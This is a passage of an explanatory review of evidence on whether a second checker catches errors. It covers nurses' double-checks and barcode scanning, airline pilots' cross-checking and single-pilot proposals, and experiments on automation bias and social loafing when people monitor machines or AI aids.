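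ISMP advises hospitals to require fewer checks and place them better. The advice is plausible because lack of time so often hinders checking, but none of the four studies tested it, so its effect on detection rates remains unknown. One English safety officer suggested a single check for ready-made intravenous products, so that staff would take independent checks of riskier drugs more seriously. Hospitals may have trouble persuading nurses, since only 5% in the Swiss survey wanted fewer double-checks and 17% wanted more.

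### Separating the checks in time and place

ISMP says that when no colleague is available, rechecking one's own work hours or days later has proved valuable, though people still find others' errors more easily than their own. Ward staff can rarely delay that long, because the patient may be waiting for pain relief.

Zhao and colleagues suggest having each nurse enter their own calculation separately into the electronic record, which would flag any difference. This might also reduce loafing, because the record would show who had calculated what. But it would take more time. One English officer reported that nurses objected to a mandatory second check in the electronic record because logging in took too long. The software also would not catch the error if both nurses copied the same misleading number from a label.

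### Barcode scanning

A barcode system compares the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging with the electronic order. A colleague's rank, remarks or effort cannot change the result, as they can when a second nurse checks. The scanner should therefore be less likely than a second nurse to miss the same errors as the first nurse.

*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that barcode scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong drug, dose, patient or route, but has little effect on doses given at the wrong time. Results varied considerably between studies, and most of the research came from the United States, where hospitals package and supply medicines differently from UK hospitals. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn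 Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) cites a study in which medication errors fell by 56% in an intensive care unit that used scanning.

Scanning checks only what the system can read. A nurse can scan the right vial and then draw up too much, or connect the right bag to the wrong line. In focus groups for *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology* (2026), hospital pharmacists said their system did not warn them when an ampoule had expired.

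Scanning also works only if staff use it. Thielges and colleagues wanted every nurse on their burn unit to scan both the wristband and the medicine at least 95% of the time. Compliance was 58% in January 2024, 33% in February and 50% in March. Mahmoud and colleagues report that use varies widely between wards in the three English trusts they are studying.

*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025) identifies several practical barriers to scanning, including missing or unusable barcodes, interruptions and systems that do not fit the way staff work. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025) describes nurses working around the electronic records on which scanning depends. They left the computer trolley in the corridor and memorised which medicines to give, or worked from a printout and signed the electronic record before or after giving the dose. Some memorised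 patients' identification details. These workarounds make the safeguard depend again on what a busy nurse expects and remembers.

### What comes with any shared check

Hospitals can redesign misleading labels and train nurses not to announce the dose, but they cannot easily hide from a second checker that someone else is responsible too. Individual feedback might reduce the loafing that results from this shared responsibility. However, hospitals can give that feedback only if someone knows which errors the nurses missed, and nobody knows about most of the missed errors on a ward.

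Planted errors avoid this problem. In the opioid simulation, assessors told each pair what they had overlooked, and the share of participants who rated their own knowledge as high rose from 22% to 79%. The researchers did not retest the pairs, so it is unclear whether the feedback helped them catch more errors.

Second checkers may work more from habit as other safeguards improve. If scanners stop most wrong-drug errors, a second nurse will find even fewer. The factory inspectors discussed earlier did worst when defects were rare, so hospitals that install scanners and keep all their old double-checks may get less from each check. The Swiss nurses who had used barcode scanning believed less strongly in double-checking than those who had not.

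## How well pilots catch each other's errors

Airline crews always have a second pilot in the cockpit, so they avoid one of the biggest obstacles to double-checking in hospitals, which is finding someone to do it. They still have to contend with habit, distraction and deference.

### How a crew cross-checks

Pilots usually set the controls from memory, in a fixed order called a flow, then use a checklist to verify the most important items. Dismukes and Berman (2010) describe the usual routine in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*. The pilot monitoring reads out an item, such as "landing gear". The pilot flying looks at it and gives the prescribed answer, "down, three green", referring to the lights that show the wheels have locked. The pilot monitoring then looks too. The pilots can therefore look at an item three times, once during the flow and twice during the checklist.

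Pilots can miss the same mistake in several checks. In 2005, maintenance staff apparently left the cabin-pressure system of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 on its manual setting. The crew overlooked this in their preflight procedure, in the checklist before engine start, and in the checklist after takeoff. As the cabin air thinned, the pilots seem to have mistaken the warning horn for a different alarm. They lost consciousness, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

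The pilot monitoring also has to make callouts, which are set phrases spoken aloud at certain points in the flight. One example is "1,000 feet to go", shortly before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude. On the approach to the runway, the pilot monitoring should call out if the aircraft's speed, engine power or descent path is not steady by a set height, often 500 or 1,000 feet above the ground. The pilot flying must then go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away.

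At US Airways, a pilot who makes an entry in the flight computer while in the air confirms it with the other pilot before activating it, according to Sumwalt and colleagues. The pilots then monitor whether the autopilot does what they intended, and intervene if it doesn't.

*Flight Path Monitoring* (2016), by the NASA researcher Barbara Burian, sets out the steps for changing heading. Both pilots listen to the controller's instruction. The pilot monitoring reads it back over the radio, and the two agree on what they heard. The pilot flying turns a knob to the new heading, and both check the number. The pilot flying then selects the autopilot mode that follows this heading, and both check the mode. Both then watch the instruments to confirm that the aircraft turns.

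This last step lets both pilots check the result as well as the setting, because a wrong turn shows on the instruments, usually in time to correct it. A nurse who gives a wrong dose, by contrast, may see no sign of the error until the drug has harmed the patient.

These steps protect the flight only if a pilot who notices a problem speaks up. An error can get through because the pilot monitoring did not see it, or saw it and said nothing. Most studies cannot show which happened.

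### What accidents can and cannot show

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators held the crew at least partly responsible. The board identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). In 53 of the 70 failures, the board considered the unchallenged error a cause of the accident.

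The 84% covers only accidents, so it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Suppose that crews make one dangerous error on each of 10,000 flights, the pilot monitoring catches 9,900 of the errors, and the other 100 flights crash. Investigators will find a monitoring failure in every accident, even though monitoring worked 99% of the time. They would find the same thing if the pilot monitoring had caught only 1,000 of the errors and 9,000 flights had crashed.

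The sample excludes flights on which someone caught the error, and the NTSB noted that it therefore could not compare successful crews with unsuccessful ones. Two other figures that Dismukes and Berman quote have the same problem. The Flight Safety Foundation found inadequate monitoring and cross-checking in 63% of approach and landing accidents, and the International Civil Aviation Organization found inadequate monitoring in half of the accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground.

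Accident records are more useful for showing which errors colleagues let pass. The NTSB recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of 51 tactical decision errors, such as continuing a bad approach, but for only 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist item. Of the 28 unchallenged decision errors, 20 were failures to act. A colleague who sees a pilot pull the wrong lever knows when to object, but one who is waiting for the captain to abandon a landing can always wait a few seconds more, hoping that the captain is about to do it.

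In 19 of the 37 accidents, a monitoring failure followed the last error that the board considered a cause, so a challenge might have been the crew's final chance to avoid the crash.

Later accidents show that a second pilot can provide little protection when the same distraction occupies both pilots. Sumwalt's *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking* describes a business jet that crashed near Pueblo, Colorado, in 2005, killing eight people. In the last 25 seconds before the aircraft stalled, the pilots discussed which way to turn if they had to abandon the landing, and then whether to deal with ice on the wings. The NTSB blamed their failure to monitor the airspeed and to follow the de-icing procedure.

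### Sixty ordinary flights

To find out how often monitoring works, researchers have to watch flights that end normally. Between 2005 and 2008, Ben Berman, an airline pilot with experience as a safety observer, sat in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 flights at three airlines, though only two of the flights were at one of them. Dismukes and Berman report the full results, which they also drew on in a shorter article about redesigning procedures.

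Before each flight, Berman read the airline's manual for that type of aircraft, then during the flight noted every visible departure from written procedure, however small. Berman also recorded whether either pilot identified the problem, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it had consequences. The researchers called the departures "deviations" because some were sensible. For instance, a pilot might skip a callout to listen to an urgent radio message.

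Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range from 1 to 38. One airline's checklists had 197 challenges and responses, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of the opportunities, so the count does not mean that the pilots were careless.

Only 161 of the 899 deviations (18%) were caught and corrected. The pilot who had made the deviation caught 17% of these, the other pilot caught 63%, and other people, such as air traffic controllers, caught most of the rest. The other pilot therefore caught only about 11% of all deviations.

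The rate varied enormously with the type of deviation:

| Deviation | Observed | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Failure to start a checklist | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Flow skipped and items set only during the checklist | 48 | 1 | 2% |
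| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1 | 1% |

Crews were best at catching errors that produced something they could see or hear. A wrong entry on the autopilot panel shows both pilots a wrong number, and a controller may query a missed instruction. A skipped check usually produces no such sign. On one flight, the first officer set a new altitude and called it out, but the captain was in conversation and never looked. Because the setting was correct, nothing revealed that he had skipped the check.

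On another flight, the first officer swapped two digits of an assigned heading, and the captain, who was steering the aircraft onto the runway, did not verify the number. According to Berman and Dismukes, neither pilot caught the error, and Berman spoke up to reduce the risk of a conflict with other traffic after takeoff. The same lapse in checking occurred on the flight with the correct altitude, where there was no error to catch.

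### How to read the 18%

A deviation counted as caught only if somebody corrected or mentioned it. If a pilot noticed one but let it go, it counted as missed, so the 18% is lower than the detection rate as defined earlier. Many of the deviations were also trivial. Of the 211 late or missing callouts, 137 were the "1,000 feet to go" call, which pilots often made only after an automatic chime had prompted them. A colleague who ignores a late callout has not necessarily failed at monitoring.

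For this reason, the 18% isn't comparable to the 78% of planted errors that pairs of nurses found in the 2026 simulation trial. The nurses were looking for errors that mattered, during a session set up for checking. Errors in setting aircraft systems are a closer comparison, since nearly all of them were real mistakes, and crews caught about half.

The method had other weaknesses. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test whether a second observer would have recorded the same events. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking, and was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. The crews also knew Berman was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual.

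Dismukes and Berman traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 flights and found that 89% had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. But 44 (8.5%) put the aircraft in a condition the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system.

The most worrying cases were unstable approaches, which occurred on 11 of the 60 flights. Two crews steadied the aircraft in time and one abandoned the landing. The other eight continued below the height at which their airline's rules required them to abandon it. All eight steadied the aircraft before touchdown, but one did so only 200 feet above the ground and landed too far along the runway. The accident investigators had found the same kind of error, with 16 failures to abandon a landing in 10 of their 37 accidents. Crews on ordinary flights evidently let this error pass too, usually without an accident.

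### Audits and incident reports

Airlines also run line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit and record errors and how crews manage them. One such study, by Klinect and colleagues in 1999, covered 314 flights. According to Dismukes and Berman, it found 1.84 errors per flight, and crews caught 36% of them. Similarly, Sumwalt and colleagues report that 64% of unintentional errors went undetected in an archive of more than 2,000 audited flights. The two sets of flights may overlap, so the second figure may not independently confirm the first. In a flight simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli, crews detected and dealt with 63% of errors.

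The audited crews caught 36% of 1.84 errors per flight, or about 0.7, while the crews Berman watched caught 18% of 15 deviations per flight, or about 2.7. Berman recorded many more small lapses, which raised the number caught but lowered the share. As with nurses' medication errors, the rate depends heavily on what the observer counts, so these figures don't show that the audited crews were twice as good.

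Auditors in one airline programme in 2000 judged that better monitoring could have eliminated 19% of errors but 69% of "undesired states", meaning unsafe conditions such as exceeding an aircraft limit. If they were right, monitoring is better at stopping errors from becoming dangerous than at preventing them. But the auditors were judging in hindsight, when it's easier to see what a pilot should have noticed.

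The largest audit covered more than 14,000 flights at a major US airline in 2013. Burian reports that crews with poor or marginal monitoring had two to three times as many mismanaged errors as crews with outstanding monitoring. Good monitoring probably explains part of this difference, but the ratings may have depended on the outcomes, since an observer who has just watched a crew overlook an error is likely to rate its monitoring as poor.

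Pilots' own reports give a different view of who catches errors. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues analysed 200 reports that airline crews sent to a confidential US reporting system between 1992 and 1996. Of the 187 reports that explained how the monitoring error was discovered, 100 listed the crew, 84 air traffic control and 23 an onboard alert, with some listing more than one.

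Controllers see the aircraft on their own screens and do not share the cockpit's distractions, so they are less likely to miss the same errors as the crew. But the reports cannot show how often controllers or pilots catch errors in general, because crews cannot report mistakes they never learn of, and a controller's query may prompt a pilot to report an error.

The aircraft had often strayed far from its assigned altitude by the time someone noticed. Among reports that gave a figure, the average deviation was 1,100 feet, slightly more than the 1,000 feet that normally separated aircraft at lower levels. Being busy did not explain all these lapses, since in 40% of the reports the crew mentioned no more than one other flight task at the time.

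### Challenging the captain

In Berman's observations, captains caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, whereas first officers caught 12.1% of those that captains made while flying. Captains made slightly more deviations as the flying pilot, averaging 4.6 per flight in the air compared with 4.2 for first officers. On these figures, first officers failed to catch about four deviations per flight, and captains about three.

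First officers may have noticed fewer deviations, or they may have noticed as many and kept quiet. Berman could not tell which from the spare seat. Simulator studies by Orasanu, Fischer and their colleagues, summarised by Dismukes and Berman, came closer to an answer. Captains were again more likely to challenge a first officer than to be challenged by one. Captains tended to give commands, while first officers tended to hint. First officers were also less likely to speak up when the error would embarrass the captain, which suggests that deference explains at least some of their silence.

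Both captains and first officers most often said they had not spoken up because they thought the error too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it, and deference was less common than either. A first officer may find it easier to call an error minor than to admit to being afraid of the captain, so these answers probably understate the effect of rank.

Staying silent about a small lapse can also be reasonable. A first officer who objects to every late callout may create a tense cockpit, and a captain who corrects everything may discourage the first officer from speaking at all. But pilots cannot always tell in the moment which errors will matter.

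In the accident study, first officers committed 54 of the 70 monitoring failures (77%), but they were also the pilot monitoring in more than 80% of the accidents, so their share is about what we would expect if rank had no effect on monitoring.

The high share of accidents in which the captain was flying is more suggestive, because pilots commonly take turns and each might be expected to fly about half the time. But captains may choose to fly when conditions are difficult, and the NTSB declined to draw a conclusion. Captains also flew more than half of Berman's uneventful flights (37 of 60).

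Individual cases show more clearly that a first officer can see a danger and fail to press the point. In one of the accidents, the captain lost track of how the remaining fuel compared with the time and distance to the airport. The first officer was concerned about the fuel but did not say so in time.

Crews who have just met may find it harder to challenge each other. The pilots were flying together for the first time in 7 of the 16 NTSB study accidents for which this was known, compared with 8 of the 56 flights in Berman's sample. Berman's first-time pairs also made more deviations, at 22.4 per flight against 14.2 for other crews, though this difference could be due to chance. These counts don't show whether unfamiliar pilots caught a smaller share of their errors.

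### Whether training helped

Airlines have tried to reduce deference through crew resource management, which trains pilots to communicate, make decisions and use the knowledge of everyone in the cockpit. In 1994 the NTSB called for all large US airlines to provide this training, along with simulator practice in challenging a colleague's errors. The board cited research showing that pilots' attitudes improved after a first course but tended to worsen again without regular reinforcement.

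By 2002, Sumwalt and colleagues thought these courses had generally made pilots better at challenging unsafe actions. But many courses taught little about how to monitor, and pilots must notice an error before they can challenge it. Berman found that after about two decades of such training, captains were still more than twice as likely as first officers to catch the other pilot's deviations, which Berman and Dismukes call "a stubborn problem".

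Nobody made a comparable count before airlines introduced the training, so the gap may once have been wider, and the remaining gap does not show that the training failed. Berman's flights also took place before the 2013 US rule that requires airlines to train pilots in monitoring, so they cannot show what that rule achieved. The evidence does show that teaching people to speak up had not solved the problem by the time of those flights.

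### Flying with one pilot

Even if the second pilot lets most deviations pass, flying with only one may be less safe. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone with the autopilot on. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined this idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

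The proposal would remove the second pilot from one of the quieter parts of the flight. In Berman's observations, 65% of deviations occurred before taxiing, during the climb or during the descent, when both pilots would still be on duty. Flying a whole trip with one pilot would remove the second pilot from those busy phases too.

A second pilot shares the work and checks the other's decisions. The simulator experiments suggest that one pilot can handle the work alone for much of a normal cruise. In an Airbus A320 simulator, lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Boredom and tiredness troubled them more, and 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls.

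A second pilot's help matters more when something goes wrong. In an Airbus A350 simulator, a complex system failure could leave a lone pilot with a high workload, although crews varied widely. When a passenger became ill, pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited. In an older NASA simulator experiment cited by the NTSB, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying the aircraft. Handing over the controls can therefore improve a captain's decision even if the other pilot never checks it.

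One incident in the A350 experiment shows how a second pilot can help by checking decisions, apart from sharing the workload. A pilot handling a medical emergency alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and it went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Workload may have contributed to the mistake, but correcting it took another person's judgement. This single case can't show how often a lone pilot would make such a mistake or how often a colleague would catch it.

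In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But the pilot who had rested was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment compared two-pilot crews with each other and did not test how a pilot copes with a fire alone. The result therefore supports the proposal less than it appears to.

### Replacing the hands and replacing the checker

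Automation can take over much of the physical work. Rutten and colleagues suggest that aircraft could guide a lone pilot through emergency steps and send the effects of a failure directly to the software that calculates the aircraft's performance. They found the checking much harder to replace. A computer might cross-check some predictable tasks, but they identified no technology or procedure that could cross-check every decision. The lone pilot would have to check the remaining decisions alone, with the same assumptions that produced any mistake.

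A colleague also notices when the other pilot falls ill or falls asleep. In a 1971 simulation cited by Rutten and colleagues, crews took an average of 90 seconds to detect that a pilot had become subtly incapacitated, ranging from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. If a flight attendant checked every 15 minutes instead, the next visit would be 7.5 minutes away on average, and the attendant might still miss the subtler signs. A pilot woken from sleep could not always take over at once, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

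The second pilot in a cockpit may be too busy with other tasks to check the first. At one airline in Berman's study, the pilot monitoring had to make every entry in the flight computer, which overloaded that pilot during descent and approach. In the incident reports, programming the flight computer was the most common competing task, mentioned in 52 of the 170 reports that listed any. Software that took over some of this work could leave the second pilot more attention for checking, provided that the crew did not also rely on the software to do the monitoring.

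The EASA research does not establish how much safety the second pilot adds. The risk assessment does not count the errors that lone pilots and two-pilot crews left uncorrected, and some of the experiments had few participants. Manufacturers also withheld details of the systems they were designing to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. They concluded that equal safety remains unproven, which is a weaker claim than saying that flying alone is more dangerous by a known amount.

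That was enough for the European regulator, EASA, to keep the second pilot. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends any change. EASA later said that single-pilot airline flights were "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). European aviation puts the burden of proof, so far unmet, on those who would remove the second person, whereas Westbrook asks hospitals to show that a second nurse helps before they require one.

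## Does a second person help when both rely on a machine?

In a cockpit or control room, automation does much of the monitoring, and people are supposed to catch its errors. When two people share that job, both usually see the same output from the same machine. They can then miss the same problem, even without influencing each other, because both were relying on a warning that the machine didn't give.

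Automation bias is the tendency to follow or wait for an automated aid instead of checking other available information. It leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which someone follows the machine's wrong advice.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

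The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of these six (noticing 97%), while students with one missed 2.44 (noticing 59%). Skitka's discussion gives 65% instead of 59%, which does not match the average. The 65% may be the rate of commission errors, since students followed the aid's wrong advice on an average of 3.92 of six occasions, or 65%.

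The 97% overstates how well the unaided students did, because Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button. On the 88 events that the aid announced correctly to the other group, unaided students responded correctly 82% of the time, compared with 94% for students with the aid.

The aid did more good than harm. Students who had it got about 11 more of those 88 events right, but lost about two through omissions and four through commissions, for a net gain of about five events in 100. Guarding against automation bias could prevent some of those six losses while keeping the 11 gains.

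The students thought that the aid announced only 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the machine does not explain these errors. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This looks like social loafing with a machine as the partner, though a correlation can't show that the feeling caused the errors.

### Two people and one aid

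Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave wrong advice six times. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

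Earlier research suggested that an audience or a partner can make people perform better, especially on familiar tasks, but that social loafing can make them perform worse. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people working in groups of three to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly in the number of errors they made. Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. In the published version of the study (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make either kind of error.

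Someone who misses 1.85 of six events misses 31% of them. If two such people checked independently, both would miss about 10% of events, or 0.57 of six. By the same reasoning, commission errors would fall from 3.25 to about 1.8. Judging by the spread of scores that Skitka reports, the experiment was very probably large enough to detect drops of this size, but it could easily have missed a drop of half an error. It therefore rules out the full benefit of two independent checkers, but not a modest one.

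The co-pilots also had to divide their attention between monitoring and multiplication problems, and a co-pilot who noticed something had to get the pilot to act on it. The experiment is closer to a busy cockpit than to an office where two people only have to check.

Skitka also varied the instructions, telling one group that they could verify the aid's advice against the map and gauges and a second group that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

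| Training | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Also taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and even they followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation, which had no effect.

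None of these measures reduced omission errors. The on-screen prompt appeared only when the aid announced something, so it could not remind anyone to look for events the aid had missed. People have to keep checking the gauges when nothing seems to call for it to catch those events, and a single lesson before the task evidently did not produce that habit.

Mosier and colleagues (2001) ran a companion study with professional pilots in a NASA simulator and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. This is evidence that trained crews make these errors too. The study did not test pilots working alone under the same conditions, so it is only weak evidence about how much a second pilot helps.

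### Checking less because someone else is checking

Skitka's experiments recorded errors but not how often people looked at the gauges. The pairs may have looked just as often as individuals and failed to act on what they saw, or each person may have looked less and relied on the other to check. Researchers in Berlin distinguished between these possibilities by using a task in which people have to click to see the information they need, so the computer records every check.

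In the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies by doing mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves, and monitored an automated system. For each reaction chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To check the diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two readings. If the participant did not start a check within five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen.

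Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the team's result would count. A partition kept partners from seeing each other's screens, and they were not allowed to talk. There were 144 diagnoses to check in about 48 minutes.

| Who was checking | Full checks | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| One person who believed a partner was checking too | 84.6 | 59% |
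| One person alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| Both partners combined | 125.0 | 87% |
| Two people at the solo rate, with unrelated gaps (calculated) | 137.0 | 95% |

The last row is the benchmark for adding a second person. People working alone skipped 22% of the diagnoses. If two people each skipped 22% independently, both would skip about 5%, leaving 137 of the 144 checked by at least one of them. The real pairs checked 12 fewer.

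That shortfall seems to come from reduced effort rather than from both partners skipping the same diagnoses. If two people each made 84.6 checks and skipped the rest independently, together they would cover about 120. The pairs covered 125, so their skipped checks overlapped no more than expected by chance.

The experiment by Cymek and colleagues gives reasonable evidence that people check less when they share the task, but almost no evidence about whether a pair still checks more than one person alone. The researchers concluded that a second person had not made the system more reliable, because the difference between 125.0 checks for pairs and 112.3 for individuals was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). But 36 participants make at most 18 pairs, and the experiment probably had about half that number. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 6 fewer checks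 with a second person to 31 more. That range includes both no gain and the 25 extra checks that two people working at the solo rate would have made.

Pairs did better than individuals at the start, but individuals gradually checked more while people with partners checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' advantage disappeared. Nobody knows whether this trend would continue over a full working shift.

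The automated system also never made a mistake during the experiment. The researchers chose this because real automation is usually very reliable, but it meant they could measure only how often people looked and couldn't measure how many failures they caught.

Two earlier Berlin experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013), also found that people checked less when they believed they had a partner, and so were more likely to overlook a failure. Neither compared a pair's combined performance with that of someone working alone.

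*Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the 2018 follow-up, made that comparison using a system that did fail. Partners each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so even together they did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, the loafing disappeared and pairs did better than individuals. They had not yet received any feedback, so the improvement came from expecting it rather than learning from it.

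This is the best evidence here that a second person can help monitor a machine, at least when people expect their checking to be assessed individually.

### How much loafing cancels out a second person

Whether loafing wipes out the benefit of a second person depends on how good one person is alone. Suppose that someone working alone catches a share *s* of errors, and each member of a pair catches a smaller share *r* because they try less hard. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, the pair catches 1 − (1 − *r*)². This equals *s*, so that the second person adds nothing, when

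*r* = 1 − √(1 − *s*)

| One person alone catches | The second person adds nothing if each catches only | Loss of individual performance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 75% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

The better people are on their own, the less loafing it takes to cancel the gain from adding a second person. If a person alone caught about 89% of failures, a 25% drop in each partner's detection rate, as in the 2018 experiment, would cancel the gain completely. In the 2016 experiment, people alone checked 78% of the diagnoses, so a pair would do no better than one person if each partner checked 53%. People with partners checked 59%, which fits the modest advantage the pairs appeared to have.

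Scott Sagan, who warned about guards at nuclear sites, made a similar calculation for larger groups. In Bunn's account, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would lower the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level, and tried 15% and 5%. The table shows the group's combined effectiveness under each assumption.

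| Number of people | No loafing | Sagan: lose 15 points per added person | Bunn: lose 15% of current level | Bunn: lose 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's assumptions, a second guard helps, a third adds nothing, and a group of five does worse than one guard. Each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 points, so with six guards none has any effectiveness left. With either of Bunn's assumptions, no group of this size does worse than a single guard. All of these rates are assumed rather than measured.

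The second person helps under all of these assumptions, so Sagan's calculation is a reason to hesitate over adding a fourth or fifth checker, but not a reason to stop at one.

All four columns are based on the assumption that loafing is the only way people affect one another's results. They leave out errors that everyone would miss for the same reason, such as one caused by the badly printed label in the earlier example.

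Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer simulation of security guards to separate these effects. Loafing made extra guards inefficient but did not by itself make the site less secure. Security got worse when each new guard also brought a risk of infiltration, because one guard working for the attackers could undermine the whole force. This result depends on how the model represents infiltration. Adding a second person to check a machine's output does not add a second faulty machine, so a fault that misleads both people limits how much the second can help but does not make the pair worse than one person.

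### A review of aviation and chemical plants

Halligan and colleagues support their doubts about double-checking in hospitals with a recent review of high-risk industries, which they say found no improvement in error detection when two people checked. The review is almost certainly *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin, Westbrook and colleagues, 2023). McMullan and colleagues searched six databases for studies outside healthcare that measured the effect of a second checker, and found nine, most of only fair quality. In all nine, two people were no better than one at detecting errors.

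Little of the review's evidence seems to come from people doing their normal jobs, although some of it concerns industries with long experience of double-checking. Four of the nine studies were psychology studies of proofreading and searching images. Two concerned aviation and three concerned chemical manufacturing. These five closely match the flight experiments by Skitka and Mosier and the simulated chemical plant in Berlin. If they are the same studies, the review repeats the evidence above and should not count as further confirmation.

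The review's conclusion is also easy to overstate, because "not superior" can mean that a small study did not detect a gain, as in the 2016 Berlin experiment. The 2018 experiment found an advantage for pairs who expected individual feedback, so the review's summary either omits that result or does not cover the study.

The group has since run its own experiment, *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), in which 198 people worked in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match items than when they had to analyse and combine information, which fits Pfeiffer and colleagues' distinction between comparing and judging in hospitals. Interruptions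 made no measurable difference.

The experiment adds to the evidence for having two checkers work separately. But it compared two ways of working in pairs, so it does not show whether either was better than one person alone.

### Clinicians who see the machine's answer

The students in Skitka's experiments did an unfamiliar task with little at stake. Clinicians have years of training and more reason to question a wrong answer, but their results are similar, with large gains and some new errors.

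BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians checked knee MRI scans for a torn ligament. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

On those figures, automation bias accounted for somewhat under 2 wrong answers per 100, while the AI's help reduced wrong answers by about 9 per 100 overall. As with the flight aid, removing the AI would have made the results worse. A second clinician who saw the same AI answer might catch some of the remaining mistakes, but the experiment did not test this. The flight experiments suggest that the second clinician would probably catch fewer mistakes than if they had not seen the answer.

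BrainFacts also reports on people who use AI to choose between job candidates. Showing them ratings on several factors, instead of a single score from zero to five, helped reduce automation bias. Emphasising that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. This is compatible with the Berlin finding that people monitor better when they expect individual feedback, because being told that a decision is yours is different from expecting someone to measure how well you made it. The hiring result also resembles Skitka's, where telling people that they must verify achieved little.

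### When a machine is a separate check and when it primes the person

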